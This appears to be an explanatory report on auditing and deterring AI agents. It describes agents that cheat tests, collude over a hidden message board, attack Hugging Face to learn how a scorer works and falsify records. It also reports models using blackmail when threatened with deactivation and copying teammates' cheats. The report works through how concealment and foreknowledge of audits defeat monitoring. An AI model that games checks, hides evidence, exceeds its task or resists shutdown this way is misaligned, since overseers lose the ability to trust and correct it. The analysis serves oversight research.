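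Audits can strengthen the training signal for a hack that fools both verifiers. Suppose four LeetCode hacks pass the weak verifier, and the strong verifier catches three and accepts the fourth. The caught hacks get a reward of −2.5 and the fourth keeps its 3.5, so its advantage rises from 1.68 to 2.25. Training would then favor whatever distinguishes that hack from the others. Wong and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can lead to evasive behavior. A strong verifier that shares errors with the weak one would miss more of these hacks.

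Li and colleagues also trained only small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and their 40-step runs were too short to show whether hacking would return later or in a new form. All the runs started after hacking had emerged, so they don't show how many audits would prevent it from starting.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers could also harm training, particularly when the developer audits the groups with the fewest passes. If only one of a model's 16 attempts at a hard problem is correct, that attempt's advantage is 3.75, the largest possible. If the strong verifier mistakenly rejects it and the developer applies the reflected penalty, its advantage becomes −3.75, and training pushes the model away from the correct solution.

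## AI agents that can hide evidence or foresee the audit

The small models in Li and colleagues' experiments could fool the weak verifier, but they could neither alter the strong verifier's input nor find out which answers it would check. AI agents that work for days on a computer network may be able to do both. Hundreds of such agents tried to deceive a nonexistent check in July 2026.

### An attack on an imaginary check

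OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They held back from submitting these flags because the published description of the benchmark, ExploitGym, had led them to expect the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's scorer apparently did neither, so the flags alone would have been enough.

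The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to defeat the check by making their records appear legitimate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary under the same title that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

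*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". The paper argues that an agent's decision to attack a check depends on whether it believes the check is real, regardless of what the scorer does. OpenAI therefore suffered the attacks that a credible check can provoke without getting any protection from it. In Java, village teams stole less when they expected an audit, but they could always build the road honestly, whereas many of the agents had no honest way to succeed.

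### When rare audits are enough

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, extend Becker's model of crime to agents that can also hide what they did. Agents may differ in how much they gain from a violation and how cheaply they can conceal it. The two economists prove that rare random audits deter every type of agent under three conditions:

1. Evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
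2. The agent cannot learn, before it acts, whether the developer will audit it.
3. The sanction can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

The condition on sanctions is easier to meet with AI agents than with people. A person can be penalized only up to what they have to lose, and may refuse a job that could ruin them. A developer can set the size of the penalty in an AI agent's training objective, although some training algorithms cancel out much of the effect of a larger penalty.

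Suppose a violation gains the agent 10 and the sanction is 400. If an audit always finds the evidence, an audit probability of 2.5% is enough to deter it, because 0.025 × 400 = 10. Now suppose the agent can spend 2 on concealment, which cuts an audit's chance of finding the evidence to one in ten. The violation then gains the agent 8, and the expected sanction per audit is 0.1 × 400 = 40. The developer has to audit 8/40 = 20% of cases, eight times as many as before.

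In general, the audit probability needed against a given method of concealment is

*p* = (*G* − *c*) / (*dS*),

where *G* is the gain, *c* the cost of concealment, *d* the chance that an audit still finds the evidence, and *S* the sanction. The developer has to audit often enough to deter the agent's best method. A larger sanction still helps as long as *d* is above zero. With a sanction of 4,000, for example, auditing 2% of cases deters the agent that conceals.

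If an agent gains more from tampering than it loses by erasing all the evidence, no audit probability or sanction will deter it. For example, an agent that gains 10 from tampering and loses 6 by erasing the evidence still nets 4, even if the developer audits every case. EY had a similar problem as Wirecard's auditor, because checking the same letters about the escrow accounts more often would have found nothing.

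An AI agent may also need very few resources of its own to hide evidence. An embezzler spends time and money on forged documents, whereas an agent can do the work on the developer's computers. Gans and Holden note that such concealment need not use any of the agent's own resources.

### How more audits can catch fewer agents

In the example, concealment takes 2 from the agent's payoff but lowers the expected sanction from 400*p* to 40*p*. The agent therefore conceals only if 360*p* is more than 2, which means an audit probability above about 0.56%.

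| Audit probability | What the agent does | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Violates openly | 0.5% |
| 1% | Violates and conceals | 0.1% |
| 5% | Violates and conceals | 0.5% |
| 15% | Violates and conceals | 1.5% |
| Above 20% | Behaves | No violations to catch |

A developer who doubles the audit probability from 0.5% to 1% catches 100 out of 100,000 violations instead of 500, and may conclude that agents are behaving better. Dividing 100 by the 1% audit probability would give an estimate of 10,000 violations, a tenth of the true number.

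Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing can lower the catch rate in this way. It can also lead undeterred agents to do more harm to others, since they may damage someone else's systems to hide evidence. A small increase in auditing can therefore be worse than no increase. In the example, a developer who can't afford to audit 20% of cases would do better to spend the money on making records harder to alter.

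### Paying to learn the draw

Suppose the agent can pay *k* to find out whether the developer will audit it, and then violates only when the answer is no. With a gain of 10, its expected profit is

10(1 − *p*) − *k*.

To remove the profit, the developer needs an audit probability of at least 1 − *k*/10, where *k* is the cost of the information. That is 90% if *k* is 1 and 40% if *k* is 6. The sanction does not affect this threshold, because this agent never incurs it.

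Rare audits with severe sanctions give agents the strongest reason to find out which cases will be audited. If undetected cheating is worth 10 to an agent, knowing the draw is worth 9.75 at an audit probability of 2.5%, because the agent can cheat safely 97.5% of the time. At an audit probability of 90%, that knowledge is worth only 1.

Agents that share what they learn can also share the effort of learning it. If it takes 700 units of effort to discover how a scorer chooses its cases, and 700 agents use the answer, the effort averages one unit per agent. METR found that some agents in the July incident risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

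The developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing which cases to audit after the agents have finished, as Georgia's election auditors did. The agents may know the audit probability, but they can't find out which cases will be audited while they work because none have been selected yet. Polluters who knew an air monitor's schedule, by contrast, could tell in advance when it would take measurements.

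A developer can also choose at random between two scoring methods. Suppose one method gives an exploit 10 points and the other gives it none, while both give honest work 5. If a coin flip decides the method, the exploit and honest work have the same average score, even though the exploit achieves nothing. Gans and Holden show that the developer can favor honest work by making the agent averse to uncertain scores. This works only if the exploit scores below honest work under the method that exposes it, after subtracting the effort of hiding it. Agents that still cheat will hide the exploit at least as thoroughly as before.

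### Credit for stopping

Losing the reward works badly as the only penalty when a task has no honest solution, because an agent that stops earns nothing anyway. If a correct answer earns a reward of 10 and the developer catches 90% of cheats, cheating still earns 1 on average.

The developer can change this by giving the agent credit for stopping and reporting that the task seems impossible. With a credit of 6, forfeiture deters cheating whenever the chance of catching it exceeds 40%. Credit also helps when audits are useless because the agent can erase all evidence. If erasing it reduces the agent's gain from cheating by 2, leaving 8, a credit above 8 makes stopping the better choice even without audits. Gans and Holden's other remedies for such cases are to improve the evidence, make concealment harder, or limit the ways the agent can do it.

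However, agents may also give up on tasks they could solve. If honest work earns 10 but takes effort worth 3, an agent nets 7, so it would rather give up and collect a credit of 8. The developer could discourage this by including some tasks with known solutions and withholding the credit when an agent gives up on one of them.

An agent that has already broken the rules can confess or continue. A light penalty for confessing encourages it to confess, but also weakens deterrence against the original violation. Gans and Holden find that leniency fails when a penalty low enough to encourage confession is too low to deter the violation. A separate, scalable penalty for continuing can achieve both aims, provided that continuing without leaving evidence is enough of a burden for the agent.

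### What failed in July 2026

In Gans and Holden's analysis, the evidence in the OpenAI incident survived, and the problems were the sanction and the timing of the draw. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and only a correct flag earned credit. The agents expected to be disqualified if the scorer caught them, but they would lose at most the credit for the task, so trying to cheat was never worse than stopping.

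Some agents had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and believed this alone would disqualify them, so they had nothing more to lose by trying to alter the record. The scorer was also fixed in advance, which made it worth investigating. OpenAI had chosen both the scoring and its timing, so it could change them without developing a better monitor.

This explanation fits the agents' written reasoning, in which the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer. It fits less well with the agents that risked their own tasks to help the group, because in the model each agent pursues its own reward. A sanction high enough to deter one self-interested agent might not deter a group in which some members accept losses for the others.

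Even when evidence survives, people may not act on it in time. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, the alert came a week after the agents had stopped using their message board. Investigators used the records to reconstruct the attack, but nobody had used them to stop it.

### An auditor with little left to find

Gans and Holden assume that the developer commits to an audit probability. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one AI model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides for itself which answers to examine. Training rewards both models.

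Suppose the auditor earns *R* for catching a bad answer, loses *F* for wrongly flagging a good one, and pays *C* for each audit. If a share *h* of answers is good, an audit is worth, on average,

(1 − *h*)*R* − *hF* − *C*.

As the solver improves, *h* rises and audits become less worthwhile. When their value falls below zero, the auditor does better not to audit. The solver can then misbehave without being caught, which makes audits worthwhile again.

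The only point at which neither side gains by changing its behavior is

*h* = (*R* − *C*) / (*R* + *F*) and *p* = *G*/*S*,

where *p* is again the audit probability, *G* the solver's gain from a bad answer and *S* the sanction. This is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses between its two actions at random. With *R* at 10, *F* at 2 and *C* at 1, 75% of answers are good. With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 400, the auditor examines 2.5% of them.

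Doubling the sanction to 800 halves the audit rate to 1.25% and still leaves a quarter of the answers bad, because *h* does not depend on the sanction. The developer has to change the auditor's incentives instead. Raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 100 increases the share of good answers to 97%.

Training may never reach the equilibrium these percentages describe. Agarwal and colleagues note that it is generally unstable, so the two models can drift away from it. They therefore added a controller that keeps trying different sets of rewards, estimates how much the developer would value the behavior each set produces, and favors the sets that seem to work best. The controller is meant to keep the solver honest while the auditor intervenes as little as possible.

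The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in a system where one agent wrote programs and another checked them. The system produced 52% fewer hallucinations (plausible but incorrect answers) than the best alternatives they tried. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems, it produced 32% fewer than a system trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward.

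The method also avoided a problem similar to giving too much credit for stopping. When the researchers trained the solver without an auditor, it ended up declining to answer almost everything. In a simplified version of the game, they valued a correct answer at 1, an undetected wrong answer at −1 and a refusal at 0.1. With these values and no auditor, refusing is better than answering only when the answer has less than a 55% chance of being right.

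A company that finds no violations in thousands of audits of AI systems will be tempted to cut the audit budget, even if the audits are the reason there are none. It could keep its auditors alert by planting known violations among the cases and rewarding the auditors who find them.

### Copying a cheat after its rejection

Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it, as Vaid's experiments with shared records showed. Each programming problem contained a faulty test that agents could pass only by using a forbidden cheat. When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

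When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Agents also cheated after an AI reviewer had checked their teammates' work. Poor detection can't explain this, because the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats.

The lack of a penalty may explain some of the copying. In the team experiments, the record also labeled honest programs as rejected if they failed the faulty test, so a rejected cheating program looked no worse than an honest one. The agents could report the faulty test instead, but the instructions gave them no clear credit for doing so.

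Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. In an experiment that isolated the effect of permission, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read this. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the method matters too.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection, especially if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record labeled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

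This is a problem for developers who choose which work to audit after it is finished. Waiting keeps agents from foreseeing which work will be audited, but an accepted cheat can spread before its audit. A developer could prevent this by hiding unaudited work from other agents, but that would slow collaboration.

Starting a fresh agent for each task may help too. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

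Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy its teammates, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Other researchers had found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's ranking may depend on how it was tested as well as on the model itself.

### Whether a written warning deters a model

Unlike a penalty applied during training, a warning in a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. A threatened loss of 400 points will deter a model only if its training has made it avoid such losses. Gans and Holden likewise caution that a nominal sanction may not change how an agent ranks its options.

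Some models behave less harmfully when told that an audit is more likely. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested three frontier models in a scenario where earlier models had used blackmail when threatened with deactivation. The prompt stated an audit probability between zero and 95%. As the probability rose, harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models discussed the probability more often in their reasoning.

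Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found a weaker and less consistent effect. They gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. In half the runs, the prompt included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. Across the five models in the planned experiment, the notice seemed to reduce cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers later added two more models, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

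| Model | Runs with cheating, no notice | Runs with cheating, auditor notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Ozer and Nti had not planned these comparisons between models, so the large drops for GPT-5.6 and Kimi need confirmation. They tested whether the prospect of a review deters a model, but the notice mentioned no penalty, so their results don't show whether a larger threat would work better.

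A model's stated motives are a poor guide to whether a warning will work. In a separate set of written dilemmas, GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of 100 refusals to take a shortcut and never cited the risk of being caught. DeepSeek and Qwen cited that risk as the main reason for 17 and 36 of their refusals, respectively. Yet the auditor notice reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 and had no clear effect on the other two.

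A different addition to the prompt eliminated cheating in all 280 runs, across all seven models. It told the agents that if a test contradicted the specification, they should follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. This gave the agents both a clearer rule and an authorized way to finish, much like credit for stopping, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

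Clarifying the instructions takes much less effort than auditing, so developers should try it first. But it works only if the developer foresees the conflict and the agent is willing to obey. In the July incident, agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

### Records that agents cannot change

Deterring agents that ignore instructions still depends on evidence of what they did. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. He argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. An agent should not be able to edit the only copy of its record.

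The evidence may become less informative even if nobody alters it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An intact log is of limited use if auditors can no longer tell from it what the agent was trying to do. In Gans and Holden's terms, *d* falls, and each time it halves, the developer must double either the number of audits or the sanction to deter the same violation.
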